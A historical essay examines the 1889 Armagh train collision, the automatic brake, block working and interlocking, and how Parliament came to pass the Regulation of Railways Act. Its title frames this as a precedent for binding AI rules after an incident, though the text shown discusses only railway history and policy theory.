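# Britain's 1889 railway safety Act after the Armagh disaster as a precedent for binding AI rules after an incident

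## The accident at Armagh and the three safety devices

Britain's Regulation of Railways Act 1889 let the Board of Trade, the government department that inspected railways and investigated accidents, order companies to adopt three safety devices on lines already open. Parliament passed it about eleven weeks after a collision near Armagh, in the north of Ireland, killed some 80 people. Whether this is a usable precedent for binding AI rules after an incident depends first on what went wrong on the hill outside Armagh, what the devices did, and which of them had anything to do with the accident.

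Ireland was then part of the United Kingdom, and private companies ran its railways. The Board could refuse to let a company open a new line until its equipment was satisfactory. But it had very little power over the equipment of existing lines, as the signal engineer Byles (1910) explained in *The First Principles of Railway Signalling*. The line from Armagh to Newry dated from 1864, before the Board began to insist on the block system, which admits only one train at a time to each section of track. The line still did not use the system in 1889.

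### The collision

On 12 June 1889 a Methodist Sunday school in Armagh set out on a day trip to the seaside at Warrenpoint. Major-General C. S. Hutchinson, the inspecting officer, reconstructed the journey from the accounts of fifteen witnesses. He signed his report, the Board of Trade's *Armagh Train Disaster on 12th June 1889*, on 8 July.

The Great Northern Railway of Ireland's depot at Dundalk had planned for 13 vehicles and chosen an engine for that load. The train left Armagh with 15, carrying about 940 people. Its driver, Thomas McGrath, had two years' experience as a driver but none on this line. He said he objected to the extra vehicles, and that the station-master, John Foster, told him other drivers did not grumble about excursion trains. Foster remembered McGrath accepting the 15 and refusing any more. James Elliott, a chief clerk from Dundalk who was in charge of the excursion,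 thought the train needed help up the hill and arranged for the engine of the next ordinary train to push it. McGrath then told him he could manage alone, and Elliott cancelled the help.

They left at 10.15. After a short level stretch the line climbs at 1 in 82 (one foot up for every 82 feet along) and then for two and a half miles at 1 in 75. The engine lost speed all the way up and stopped at 10.33 by Elliott's watch, about 200 yards short of the top.

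Elliott decided to take the train on in two parts. The siding at the next station, Hamilton's Bawn, about a mile and a half ahead, had room for perhaps five vehicles, so he told the assistant guard, William Moorhead, to divide the train between the fifth and the sixth. Moorhead parted the brake pipes, put a stone behind a wheel of the sixth vehicle and undid the couplings. Parting the pipes released the continuous brake, which the driver worked from the engine, on all the vehicles behind the gap. Those ten loaded vehicles now stood on a 1 in 75 slope, with only a hand brake in the last carriage and a few stones to hold them. Thomas Henry, the guard responsible for the hand brake, was on the ground because Elliott had sent him to put more stones under the wheels.

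McGrath let the engine drop back slightly to get his five vehicles moving. Moorhead felt his van move 12 or 18 inches. The bump pushed the sixth vehicle over its stone, and nine vehicles rolled back on to the brake carriage. The stones crumbled, and all ten began to move. Moorhead ran after them to hook them on again and fell twice. Henry climbed back into his van, where he and two passengers tried to force the brake handle round another turn.

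Meanwhile the ordinary train had left Armagh at 10.38 or 10.39. If the watches agreed, the excursion train had by then been standing on the line ahead of it for about five minutes, and nobody at Armagh station knew. The driver, Patrick Murphy, came round a curve and saw the runaway vehicles about 500 yards away. He had slowed from about 25 miles an hour to about 5 when they hit his train. The ten vehicles had run a mile and a half and, by Hutchinson's estimate, were travelling at 40 miles an hour. The last three were smashed to pieces, and most of the wreckage fell down a 46-foot embankment.

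Hutchinson counted 78 dead by the date of his report, 22 of them aged 15 or under, and 260 injured. Later counts of the dead are usually 80, but some are higher. In June 2014, BBC News' *Armagh train disaster remembered 125 years on* gave 89 and The Irish Times' *A runaway disaster* gave 88. Two of the 14 passengers in the ordinary train complained of slight injuries.

### The automatic brake

Both trains had a simple vacuum brake, a kind of continuous brake (one that acts along the whole train). To apply it, the driver used steam to suck air out of a pipe that ran the length of the train, and the vacuum pulled the brake blocks against the wheels. To release it, he let the air back in. The brake worked only while the pipe was intact, so it failed if the train came apart, which was when it was most needed.

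An automatic brake works the other way round. While the train runs, the engine maintains a vacuum in the pipe, or air pressure in the version by the American inventor George Westinghouse, and this holds the brake blocks off the wheels. Each vehicle carries what it needs to apply its own brake, so if the pipe parts and the vacuum or pressure is lost, the brakes go on by themselves on both sides of the break.

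At Armagh, an automatic brake would have braked the rear ten vehicles when Moorhead parted the pipes, or kept them braked if they were already. Hutchinson thought the vehicles would then have stayed where they were, however the engine bumped them, and that the collision "would in all human probability have been prevented". He had recommended an automatic brake to the same company after a similar collision eleven years earlier, but accepting his conclusion takes little trust in his impartiality, because it follows from how the two brakes work.

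He also noticed a second, smaller runaway. The collision tore the engine of the ordinary train away from its tender and broke the rest of the train in two, which left its simple vacuum brake useless. Both pieces started back down the hill towards Armagh. Murphy, still clinging to the tender, stopped one piece with a hand brake, and his guard stopped the other. An automatic brake would have stopped both pieces without the men's help.

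The problems extended beyond one train. On 15 July Sir Michael Hicks Beach, the minister who headed the Board of Trade, told the Commons that none of the company's engines or carriages had a brake that met the Board's requirements, and that the company used the block system on 23 of its 518 miles. The exchange is in Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates.

### Block working

The Armagh line used two systems to keep trains apart, and on 12 June the staff followed both correctly.

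One was the train staff and ticket, which protected against trains meeting head-on. Each section of a single-track line had one wooden staff. A driver could enter the section only if he carried the staff, or if someone showed it to him and gave him a ticket. Since the staff could not be at both ends at once, two trains could not set out towards each other. McGrath had a ticket and Murphy, behind him, had the staff. But as Byles pointed out, the system did not stop a second train from following the first immediately.

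The company kept trains apart by time-interval working, which let one train follow another after a fixed number of minutes. Foster gave the interval between two passenger trains as 10 minutes. Murphy's ordinary train left more than 20 minutes after the excursion, so the rule allowed it. The defect of this system is that the time since a train left doesn't show where the train is now. If it stops between stations, its safety depends on someone walking back along the line to warn the next driver with flags and detonators (small charges that explode under a wheel).

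The block system separates trains by distance instead of by time. Rapier's *Fixed Signals of Railways*, presented to the Institution of Civil Engineers in 1874, describes it using two signalmen, A and B, at either end of a section. A may not send a second train towards B until B has telegraphed that the first one has arrived. Rapier called this the "absolute" block, as opposed to a "permissive" version in which B asked A to hold trains back only when something was wrong. Some railwaymen preferred the permissive version because it let trains follow one another more quickly. Rapier thought it gave very little protection, since B's message could easily reach A just after a train had gone.

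By 1910 the routine, in Byles's account, ran like this:

1. A rings a bell code that asks B whether the line is clear for a train.
2. B checks that the last train has gone and that the track is clear for a quarter of a mile beyond his first signal. If so, he repeats the code and turns an indicator, which A can also see, to "line clear".
3. A lowers his signal. When the train passes him he sends two beats on the bell, and B turns the indicator to "train on line". A must now hold every later train.
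4. When the train reaches B, he looks for the lamp on its last vehicle. Only if he sees it does he send the signal that frees the section, because a missing lamp means that part of the train may still be out on the line.

If the Armagh line had worked this way, Murphy's train would have stayed at the platform, because the excursion train never reached the far end of its section and no release would have come back. Block working would not have stopped the runaway, though, because it only controls which trains enter the front of a section and cannot keep ten vehicles from rolling out of the wrong end. On double track, companies guarded against this with catch-points, sprung rails that derail anything running backwards. Byles explained that catch-points are impossible on a single track because they would also derail every train properly coming the other way.

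Hutchinson claimed less for the block system than for the brake. Under the block system, he reasoned, the runaway vehicles would still have run down to Armagh, but they would have lost some speed on the gentler 1 in 82 slope and more on 400 yards of level track, then struck a standing engine instead of one coming towards them. If the signalman had left the points set for the goods yard, they would have slowed over another 165 yards of level track before hitting buffer stops or wagons. He thought the results would have been much less serious in either case.

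Hutchinson's conclusion here is less certain than his finding about the brake, because it assumes that the vehicles had already reached their top speed, about 40 miles an hour, when they met Murphy's engine. They had come down a mile and a half of hill and had about the same distance left to descend. Without friction, a mile and a half at 1 in 75 would have brought them to 56 miles an hour, so at 40 they must have lost roughly half their energy to friction, air resistance and the hand brake. If that resistance had stayed the same, they would have reached the foot of the hill at around 55 miles an hour and the platform at a little over 50, which is faster than the 45 at which the two trains closed. Air resistance grows with speed, so the true figure would have been lower, and Hutchinson may have been right about the top speed if the hand brake was dragging hard. But he also concluded that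 the hand brake was probably not fully on. Block working would certainly have kept a moving train out of the runaway's path, but it is much less certain how many lives that would have saved.

### Interlocking

The third device, interlocking, mechanically links a signalman's levers so that he cannot set signals and points in contradictory ways. Points are the movable rails that lead a train from one track to another. Without interlocking, a signalman could clear a signal but forget to set the points, and the train could go onto the wrong track.

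In a simple example, a branch joins a main line, and the signalman has one lever for the points, one for the main-line signal and one for the branch signal. Each lever has two positions, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations.

| Points set for | Main-line signal | Branch signal | Outcome | Does the frame allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main line | Danger | Danger | Both trains wait | Yes |
| Main line | Clear | Danger | Main-line train passes | Yes |
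| Main line | Danger | Clear | Branch train meets points set against it | No |
| Main line | Clear | Clear | Both trains head for the junction | No |
| Branch | Danger | Danger | Both trains wait | Yes |
| Branch | Danger | Clear | Branch train passes | Yes |
| Branch | Clear | Danger | Main-line train meets points set against it | No |
| Branch | Clear | Clear | Both trains head for the junction | No |

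Four of the eight are safe, and the frame that holds the levers blocks the other four. Byles illustrated one common design. Each lever moves a flat metal slide with notches cut in its edge, and loose pieces of metal sit between the slides. When the signalman pulls the main-line signal lever, its slide pushes one of these pieces sideways into a notch in the points slide, which locks the points lever until he puts the signal back. If the points are set for the branch, the notch is not lined up with the loose piece, so the piece cannot move sideways and the signal lever will not move.

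To change the route from the main line to the branch, the signalman must put the main-line signal back to danger, then move the points, then clear the branch signal. Every change of route therefore includes a moment when both signals are at danger. The frame checks only the levers, though. If the rod between a lever and its points breaks, the lever can move while the points stay put. Engineers later added separate detectors on the track to catch that fault.

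Interlocking had no bearing on the accident at Armagh. No signalman gave a contradictory signal, and no train took a wrong route. Hutchinson did not mention interlocking in his report, even in the closing pages on possible remedies. He mentioned points only once in those pages, when he speculated about the goods yard. Even with an interlocking frame, the signalman would have had to judge whether to send the runaway into the yard or along the platform, because he may leave the points either way when the signals are at danger, as the table shows. The accident therefore cannot explain why Parliament put interlocking in the Act.

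### Broken rules and a working hand brake

There was good evidence for blaming the staff rather than the equipment, and Hutchinson supplied most of it. On 22 June he ran two tests on the same hill with a similar train. It had twelve of the original vehicles and three substitutes for those the collision had destroyed, with weights in place of the passengers.

The first question was whether the engine could pull the train up the bank. In the trial, with an experienced driver, it climbed at a steady 15 miles an hour, and Hutchinson concluded that McGrath had mismanaged it. The foreman at the Dundalk engine shed thought someone had meddled with a brake on the way up, and McGrath thought the engine had steamed better on the day of the trial. In any case, the margin was thin. By the usual formula, the engine could pull about 186 tons up that slope at that speed, and the trial train weighed about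 185½. On the 1 in 70 gradients further along the route, the limit was 174 tons even at 10 miles an hour on dry rails, so a better driver might still have got stuck there.

The second question was whether one hand brake could hold ten carriages. Hutchinson put no stones under the rear wheels and had the front portion bump the rear one, as McGrath had done, and the ten vehicles did not move. He inferred that at Armagh either Henry had not put the brake fully on, or one of the passengers crammed into the brake compartment had turned the handle while Henry was outside. He gave Henry the benefit of the doubt. The brake carriage from the accident was in pieces, so Hutchinson had to test a similar one, which could not show whether the original brake worked. The evidence that it was in order came from two of the company's carriage examiners, who had seen it hold that morning, and from the state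 of the parts in the wreckage. Elliott, who watched the wheels turning, believed it was faulty.

The company's own rule book covered the situation almost exactly. One rule required a guard to go back 1,200 yards at once to stop any following train. Another required the guard of a heavy train on an incline to stay in his van until he was sure his brake would hold, and forbade anyone to move the train again until he was back in it. Elliott's plan broke both rules. Hutchinson worked out that it would not have saved time either, because the divided train could not have left Hamilton's Bawn before 10.55, about when it would have got there if Elliott had waited for the ordinary train to push it. He held Elliott "most responsible" for the immediate cause. Elliott gave his evidence from prison. The Irish Times recounts that one jury could not agree about him and that he was acquitted at a second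 trial. The Board delayed publishing the report because of the criminal charges, and the company received its printed copies only on 7 November, more than two months after the Act became law.

The existing equipment would probably have been enough to prevent the accident if Elliott and the others had followed the rules. An automatic brake would have held the carriages on the hill even if they had broken every one of those rules. The case for requiring the brake rests on that fact and on the reasonable expectation that tired or hurried people will keep breaking rules.

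Hutchinson judged that sprags in the wheels of the rear carriage would also "in all probability" have kept it from moving, which is close to what he said of the automatic brake. Sprags are lengths of wood pushed between the spokes of a wheel to stop it turning. Goods trains carried them but passenger trains did not, and Elliott had asked Henry for some before he settled for stones. Hutchinson recommended that passenger vans carry sprags, and he wanted excursion trains on steep lines limited to about ten vehicles. He also raised the question of a law to make the block system compulsory on old lines. On brakes, he wrote that he had no need to say more, because Hicks Beach had already told Parliament that he would bring in a bill for compulsory automatic brakes if the inspector found that they would have prevented the collision.

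## Whether one accident produced the Act of 1889

The evidence is strong that the Armagh disaster was a trigger for the Act of 1889, meaning an event that determines when a law passes, whether or not it explains why people wanted the law or what the law contains. Short accounts of the disaster usually go further and present the Act as its direct result. But the accident mostly doesn't explain why people wanted such a law or why it covered brakes, block working and interlocking, because inspectors, a Royal Commission and a group of MPs had been asking for much the same powers for years.

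### Power over new lines only

Government inspection of railways began with an Act of 1840, which required companies to notify the Board of Trade before opening a line and allowed the Board's inspectors to examine it. An Act of 1842 let the Board postpone the opening if the inspector thought the line unsafe. The inspectors also investigated accidents, and an Act of 1871 gave their inquiries and published reports a firmer legal basis.

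As Byles pointed out, the power to insist on equipment did not cover existing lines. A company that opened a quiet branch in the 1880s had to equip it to modern standards, while older main lines with far more trains could stay as they were. Even the power over new lines was weaker than it looked. Before a single-track line opened, its directors promised the Board that they would work it by one of three safe methods. Francis Channing, the Liberal MP who led the campaign for a safety law, told the Commons in 1886 that he believed no court would enforce that promise, according to Hansard.

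The Board found one way to put pressure on unwilling companies. They often needed a private Act of Parliament, and the minister could oppose the Bill. A. J. Mundella, who headed the Board in 1886, later described how his predecessor Joseph Chamberlain had dealt with a run-down Scottish line that ignored the Board's inspectors' reports. When the company brought a Bill to Parliament, Chamberlain told it he would oppose that Bill and every later one until it met the safety requirements. The threat worked only on companies that wanted something from Parliament. Channing thought the Board should have the power by statute and not have to rely on "stratagem and obstruction".

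Ministers of both parties defended the arrangement on principle. They argued that a company ordered by the Board to use a particular device would no longer be fully responsible for safety. They also held that a company's fear of paying damages and losing customers was a better safeguard than any official. Channing answered that compensation for injuries came to less than 1 per cent of the companies' working costs, and that drivers and signalmen, but never directors, stood trial after accidents. J. C. Bolton, speaking for the Caledonian company, replied that one recent accident had cost it £55,000, when the train involved had earned about £10 in fares.

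Both men could have been right, because a serious accident could badly hurt a company in one year while the average cost of accidents was still too low to justify new equipment everywhere. In an earlier debate Colonel Makins, another railway MP, had said automatic brakes would cost his own company £75,000 to £80,000, plus £5,000 or £6,000 a year for upkeep. A director who expected no serious accident for a decade had little financial reason to spend that.

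### Circulars, returns and the warning of 1878

The Board could not give orders, so it tried persuasion and publicity. It told the companies in a circular of September 1858 that most trains had too little brake power to prevent accidents. A Royal Commission on Railway Accidents, which sat from 1874 to 1877, had the brakes tested. Express trains running at 45 to 48 miles an hour, below their usual top speed, needed 800 to 1,200 yards to stop. This surprised railway officials, and some managers had thought trains could easily stop within 200 to 400 yards. The Commission recommended a legal duty to fit brakes that could stop any train within 500 yards.

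The companies got another circular, dated 30 August 1877, instead of a law. It described what a satisfactory brake must do: act instantly, work along the whole train, and apply itself in an accident. The Board sent it to small companies as well as large ones and said there was no reason for further delay. But according to Hansard, Hicks Beach, the minister in 1889, had to tell the Commons in May 1888 that the Board had no power to make anyone adopt any particular brake.

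Parliament did compel the companies to publish information. Under an Act of 1873 they reported how far they had adopted block working and interlocking, and under an Act of 1878 they reported twice a year on their brakes. Hicks Beach summarised the results on 8 May 1888, in figures preserved by Hansard:

| Share of the United Kingdom's railways | 1873 | 1880 | 1887 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double-track line under the absolute block system | 49% | – | 93% |
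| Points and signals interlocked | 39% | – | 89% |
| Engines with brakes fully meeting the 1877 circular | – | 12% | 54% |
| Carriages with brakes fully meeting the 1877 circular | – | 7% | 59% |

So most companies were adopting the devices without a law, though brakes lagged well behind signalling. Hicks Beach thought this showed that the existing policy worked, and he noted that one passenger had died for every 5.5 million journeys in 1874 and one for every 90.5 million in 1886. The choice of years exaggerated a real improvement. By Mundella's figures, 76 passengers died in 1874 and only 17 in 1875.

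The returns also made the companies look safer than they were. The Manchester, Sheffield and Lincolnshire Railway had reported that it used the absolute block system. But in September 1887, during the Doncaster races, it suspended the system at Hexthorpe to get more trains through and put men with flags beside the track instead. One train ran into another, and 25 people died. The inquiry found that the company had been suspending the system in race week for years.

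Some companies were well below the national averages. The four main Irish companies together had only one engine and six vehicles with a brake that met the 1877 conditions. The Great Northern of Ireland had none, despite Hutchinson's recommendation in 1878, after two parts of one of its trains separated and collided. The company's secretary told him at the time that the simple vacuum brake was only on trial and that the company had not yet chosen which brake to adopt. The company was still using the simple vacuum brake eleven years later, as Hicks Beach confirmed to the Commons in July 1889. The company and the Board therefore learned very little about the brake from the accident that they had not known since 1878.

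After a fatal derailment at Wennington Junction in Lancashire in 1880, a Board of Trade inspector complained that the Board had been pointing out the need for more brake power for over twenty years. Most of the main railway companies had resisted, he wrote, and the Board had no legal power to make them do what was right.

Some MPs wanted the government to have the power to require efficient brakes a decade before Armagh. On 13 June 1879, William Baxter told the Commons that the inspectors had investigated 1,234 accidents between 1870 and 1876. They reported that efficient brakes would have prevented 952 of them or made them less serious. Hansard also records the railway directors' objections that no perfect brake existed yet and that inventors would double their prices as soon as Parliament made brakes compulsory. The chairman of the London and North Western, one of the largest companies,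 had told his shareholders that no man in his senses would risk a train with a self-acting brake.

Baxter wanted to move a resolution calling for compulsory brakes by a fixed date, but the rules of the House prevented him. Soon afterwards, another member asked whether the Board would do more to publicise its conditions for brakes. According to Hansard, the Board's spokesman answered that it was thinking of drawing the companies' attention to the debate.

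### The promise of May 1888

In 1877 the Royal Commission had asked for wider powers for the Board. Chamberlain included a version of them in an 1884 Bill, which did not pass. Channing's Bill followed in 1886, supported by nearly 200 petitions from railway workers. Among much else, it would have let the Board order interlocking and continuous brakes on existing lines. The Commons gave it a second reading, approving it in principle. The railway directors who spoke did not oppose that step, but they wanted a select committee to examine the details. The Bill got no further. Hansard records Channing reintroducing it in August 1886, January 1887 and February 1888.

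In May 1888 he instead proposed a motion calling for legislation to extend the Board's powers. He relied heavily on Hexthorpe and on two accidents near Penistone, in Yorkshire, on the same company's line. Hicks Beach did not want the Board to take over the direction of the railways, and he would not impose any method of coupling wagons while engineers were still arguing about it. He conceded that there was a case for letting the Board enforce block working, interlocking and "some sort of continuous brake". He promised to look into these points and to ask Parliament to deal with them "at the earliest opportunity he could find".

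This is the "promised legislation" that Channing mentioned after Armagh. Its wording left Hicks Beach plenty of discretion, but Mundella, speaking for the opposition, took it as a promise to legislate on all three devices and urged Channing to accept it. Channing withdrew his motion, though Edward Harrington, an Irish member, still wanted a vote. Harrington said such motions drew much sympathy from both sides, but then their movers withdrew them and nothing happened.

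No Bill followed for the next thirteen months. According to Hansard, Hicks Beach said in June 1888 that he had "no hope" of introducing one that session, and when Channing asked again on 5 March 1889, the minister said that other subjects must come first and that he needed more information on some points, especially couplings.

The accident happened on 12 June, and six days later Channing asked Hicks Beach to proceed with the promised legislation immediately. Hicks Beach replied that he could not yet say whether a better brake would have prevented the collision. If Hutchinson found that it would have, he would consider whether he could deal with the subject in the current session. The government had just told the House that it would take on no new controversial business, and according to Hansard, he hoped such a Bill would not count as controversial.

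The best evidence that the accident set the date is that the minister changed his answer to the same request from the same MP, from "not yet" in March to "perhaps this session" in June. He linked the change to the inspector's findings on Armagh. The timing would be hard to explain without the accident.

Armagh may also have affected one detail of the Act, the type of brake it required. In 1888 Hicks Beach had spoken only of some sort of continuous brake, and after the accident he committed himself to an automatic one. But he may have meant in 1888 only that he would not choose between rival makers. Even if the accident did change his mind, his own department, the Board of Trade, had been asking for automatic brakes since 1877.

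### The accidents of 1888

Hicks Beach did not rest the case on Armagh alone. On 2 August 1889, when he asked the Commons to approve the Bill in principle, he began with the inspectors' report on the accidents of the previous year, which members had not yet received. He went through several types of accident and gave the number in which the lack of a safety device had played a part. The figures in Hansard come to this:

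| Type of accident in 1888 | No proper block working | No adequate brake | No proper interlocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train entered a station too fast | – | 2 | – |
| Collision at a junction | 2 | 1 | – |
| Accident at a siding | 3 | 2 | – |
| Trains or engines met head-on | 1 | – | 1 |
| Total | 6 | 5 | 1 |

In another head-on collision, the company had block working but operated it badly. The inspectors also commented on long working hours in two of the accidents at sidings. Hicks Beach discussed Armagh only after this list, when he quoted Hutchinson's conclusions about the brake and the block system.

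The minister chose which accidents to list, and he did not say how many accidents of all kinds there had been in 1888 or how many people had died in the ones he counted. Only one case on the list concerned interlocking, but Armagh did not concern it at all. Interlocking was in the Bill because the Board had been pressing for it for years and most companies already had it.

Later in the debate, Channing said that the House had discussed the proposals repeatedly. He also mentioned that the Brighton company had published a list of serious accidents that its automatic brakes had prevented. This was useful evidence that accident reports seldom supply, because a prevented accident usually doesn't lead to an inquiry. But the company had chosen the brake and had reason to be pleased with it, so its list could not show how often the brake failed.

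### Bad accidents that brought no such law

If a terrible accident were enough to produce a law of this kind, Britain would have had one much sooner.

| Accident | Deaths | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Abergele, 1868 | 33 | Runaway goods wagons carrying paraffin hit the Irish mail train |
| Near Guildford, 1873 | 3 | A train hit a bullock and left the rails |
| Abbots Ripton, 1876 | 13 | Snow and ice held signals at clear, and an express ran into a coal train |
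| Tay Bridge, 1879 | about 75 | The bridge fell in a gale with a train on it |
| Penistone, 1884 | 24 | An axle broke, the train parted and its brake failed |
| Hexthorpe, 1887 | 25 | A train ran into another after the company suspended block working |

The obvious difference in 1889 is the number of deaths, but a high death toll seems to help a proposal only if the proposal would have prevented the deaths. Armagh killed more than twice as many people as any other accident in the table except the Tay Bridge, which killed nearly as many. No general power over old lines followed the Tay Bridge accident, and there was no reason for one to follow, since better brakes and signals would not have kept the bridge up. Abbots Ripton was similarly awkward for reformers, because the line already had block working and the signals failed.

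The closest comparison is the Penistone accident of 1884. As at Armagh, the train had a continuous brake that was not automatic, so the brake did not stop the carriages when the train came apart. The company did nothing about its brakes, and in September 1886 the same defect contributed to another collision at Penistone, which injured 23 people. Hutchinson, who reported on the second accident, complained that the company had not heeded the warning of the first. He thought a good automatic brake might have made the results of the 1884 accident considerably less serious. A clear technical finding was therefore not new in 1889, although Hutchinson went further on Armagh, where he thought an automatic brake would have prevented the collision altogether.

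It is harder to assess whether the age of the victims influenced MPs. The Spectator, a London weekly, reported three days after the accident that the train had carried a thousand boys and girls with their teachers and friends. That exaggerated the number of children, but it shows how newspaper readers first heard of the accident. Hicks Beach did not mention children in his answer of 18 June or his speech of 2 August, and Channing did not mention them when he demanded legislation. Both men talked about brakes, circulars and inspectors' reports. Members may have felt more than they said, but these debates contain little evidence that the victims' age made a difference.

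The Board was better prepared to legislate in 1889 than after most of the earlier accidents. It had a list of devices, a minister who had more or less promised a law, and an opposition spokesman who had urged him to hurry. But preparation had not been enough in 1884, when Chamberlain was in office and had put a Bill forward. Penistone killed 24 people that July, and there was still no Act. By 1889 far more trains had suitable brakes, so a law would impose new costs on fewer companies. Armagh also killed more than three times as many people as Penistone. Comparing the two accidents cannot show which difference mattered more.

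The Hexthorpe accident is a reason to doubt that Armagh alone produced the Act. It happened less than eight months before the debate of May 1888, and Channing cited it throughout his speech. It probably helped him get the promise, and Armagh then made the promise hard to put off.

### Focusing events and policy windows

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon described three things that develop largely independently in a government: the problems people are paying attention to, the solutions specialists have worked out, and the political situation. A new policy becomes likely when all three come together, in what Kingdon called a policy window. These windows close quickly, so the people who use them usually already have a proposal and have been waiting for a problem to attach it to.

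Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) looks more closely at the events that open such windows. It defines a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that causes harm or suggests that greater harm is possible. The harm falls on a particular place or group, and the public and policymakers learn of the event at almost the same time. The last condition matters because defenders of existing policy then have no chance to keep the problem quiet or define it first.

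Armagh fits Birkland's definition, and the months around it fit Kingdon's scheme well. The solution had existed since the 1870s and the political commitment since May 1888, but other business kept taking priority over safety. Channing had the proposal, and he was calling for it in the Commons when some of the injured must still have been in hospital.

The theory also helps to explain which deaths got political attention. Only eight passengers died in train accidents in 1886, while 459 railway workers were killed that year, many of them crushed between wagons. At that rate, about every nine weeks as many workers died as people were killed at Armagh. The workers mostly died one at a time, in goods yards, and their deaths drew little notice. M'Laren, the MP for Crewe, a railway town, said in 1888 that the press protected passengers, because any great accident drew the country's attention, but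 did much less for the workers.

Safer couplings would have prevented many of those deaths. Channing's Bill of 1886 included a power to require them, and the Commons approved the Bill in principle. Yet the Act of 1889 left couplings out, and Hansard shows that Channing was still asking the government to act on the 1886 vote in April 1899. The delay suggests how long a safety measure could wait without a disaster like Armagh. The comparison is imperfect, because engineers had not agreed on a coupling and the owners of private wagons opposed the change.

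Unless someone can identify an open window before knowing the result, the theory comes close to restating the outcome when it is used to infer that a window was open in 1889 because an Act passed, and shut in 1884 because none did. Birkland addressed this problem by comparing many events of several kinds, including earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that their effects on policy varied greatly. A single success cannot show how often a disaster leads to a law, how many deaths it takes, or whether a smaller accident would have been enough in 1889.

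It is unclear what would have happened if the stones under the carriage wheels had held. Hicks Beach might have found time for a Bill in 1890 or 1891, since he had promised one and the opposition would have reminded him. He might also have dropped the idea as the share of trains with good brakes rose and the need seemed less pressing. Most passengers would have become safer either way, but those on the Great Northern of Ireland could expect less from voluntary progress, given the company's record since 1878.

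## Why Parliament acted in eleven weeks, and what it left out

To say that a policy window was open in 1889 explains little unless there is a way to recognise one before a law passes. The readiness of the safety devices is a promising sign to look for, because the Board of Trade had been counting brakes, block sections and interlocked junctions for years before the accident. Call a remedy mature if it meets four conditions:

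- People understand the hazard.
- The remedy works in daily use, and not only in trials.
- Inspectors can check whether a company has complied.
- Whoever has to pay can bear the cost.

If maturity explains the Act, brakes, block working and interlocking should meet all four conditions, and each measure that Parliament dropped should fail at least one. The explanation mostly fits the measures in the Act, but it fits those left out less well, because the minister rejected a cheap tool for coupling wagons that at least one large company already used.

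### Two Bills

Hicks Beach needed two Bills to get the Act passed. The dates below come from Hansard, except the last, which comes from *Note sur l'organisation et le fonctionnement du block system* (1898) by the French railway engineer Alfred Mange.

| Date in 1889 | What happened | Days since the accident |
|---|---|---|
| 15 July | Hicks Beach presents the first Bill | 33 |
| 23 July | A member objects to its second reading | 41 |
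| 29 July | Another member objects, and Hicks Beach withdraws it | 47 |
| 30 July | He presents the second Bill | 48 |
| 2 August | The Commons approve it in principle | 51 |
| 12 August | The Commons pass it | 61 |
| 22 August | The Lords approve it in principle | 71 |
| 30 August | It becomes law | 79 |

Nearly five of the eleven weeks passed before any Bill was introduced, because Hicks Beach wanted Hutchinson's findings first. The second Bill then took only a month to pass.

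The first Bill went well beyond the three devices. According to Hansard, Hicks Beach said on 23 July that it would also let the Board enforce an improved system of coupling wagons, and bridges instead of level crossings where public safety required them. But the coupling clauses had met "very large and persistent opposition", and he thought no Bill could pass that session against real opposition. He offered to drop the coupling clauses in committee if the House approved the rest that night. An unnamed member said "I object", and the House postponed the Bill.

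Two days later Channing asked whether the Bill could be taken at an hour when individual obstructors could not defeat it. Hansard records that W. H. Smith, who led the government in the Commons, answered that so much business had been delayed that the measure "must take its chance". When Hicks Beach tried again on 29 July, Storey, the member for Sunderland, objected because he wanted a stronger law. According to Hansard, he said the Bill would not be worth having without the coupling clauses. Hicks Beach withdrew it.

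According to Hansard, the replacement bill he presented the next day dropped the provisions on couplings, the power over level crossings, and the clauses on station subways and carriage design. He told the Commons on 2 August that he had consulted people around the country and kept provisions "to which I believe no objection can be taken", according to Hansard.

The Bill met little opposition in the House after that. While Channing was speaking in support of it, someone said that fewer than the required 40 members were present, but a count found enough. On 5 August W. M. Murphy, a Dublin member, asked for more time to propose amendments for "weak companies". Mundella begged him to let the Bill proceed, saying that no part of the Queen's dominions needed it more than Ireland. According to Hansard, Murphy insisted on the delay but denied any wish to obstruct, the Commons passed the Bill a week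 later, and it reached the Lords on 15 August. The government had given notice there of a motion to suspend the usual rules and speed the Bill's passage, but on 22 August it found that it did not need to do so that day.

### How ready the brakes were

The Royal Commission on Railway Accidents tested eight brakes near Newark, in Nottinghamshire, in June 1875. Charles Francis Adams, a Massachusetts railroad commissioner, described the trials in *The Battle of the Brakes* (1879). Each brake was fitted to its own train of an engine and thirteen carriages. Two engineers, helped by officers and men of the Royal Engineers, made about seventy runs over six working days. Westinghouse's automatic brake was the clear winner.

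From these results the Commission worked out how quickly a train with a good brake should stop on level track. It allowed 275 yards from 50 miles an hour, and changed the distance roughly with the square of the speed:

distance in yards ≈ 275 × (speed in miles an hour ÷ 50)²

Stopping distance grows with the square of speed because a brake applying a steady force has to absorb the train's kinetic energy, which grows at the same rate. The formula gives a stopping distance of 243 yards at 47 miles an hour, whereas trains with only hand brakes took 1,120 yards at about that speed. The Commission wanted a legal limit of 500 yards, which the formula reaches at about 67 miles an hour, so a good brake could easily meet the limit at ordinary speeds.

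The automatic brake did well at Newark but was not yet mature. When the Board listed its conditions for a satisfactory brake in 1877, Adams thought that Westinghouse's and at most one other met them. A law based on those conditions would have given the whole market to one or two patent holders. At the end of 1878, only about a sixth of engines and a fifth of carriages had a continuous brake of any kind, and the simple vacuum brake was about twice as common as Westinghouse's.

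MPs also had reason to be careful about whose advice they took. Henry Tyler, who had just retired as the Board's chief inspector, recommended the Westinghouse brake in a public lecture and told his audience that he was considering an offer to join Westinghouse's company. The engineer in charge of the London and North Western's locomotives had co-invented and part-owned a rival emergency brake that did not meet the Board's conditions. The railway had fitted it to 2,052 carriages by June 1879.

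Incompatible brakes were also a practical difficulty. A member of the Lords pointed out in 1876 that carriages ran daily from London to Inverness and Aberdeen over the lines of four or five companies (Hansard). If those companies chose different brakes, a through train might have no continuous brake that worked along its whole length. Some companies paid to fit two or even three kinds of brake to the same carriage. Channing told the Commons in 1886 that this problem was being solved.

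By 1889, according to Lord Balfour, who took the Bill through the Lords, several brakes in regular use met all the conditions. He said the Board did not intend to name one. His five conditions, recorded in Hansard, are nearly the same as the five in the 1877 circular. Nobody had to invent the technical part of the Bill in July 1889, which must have saved time.

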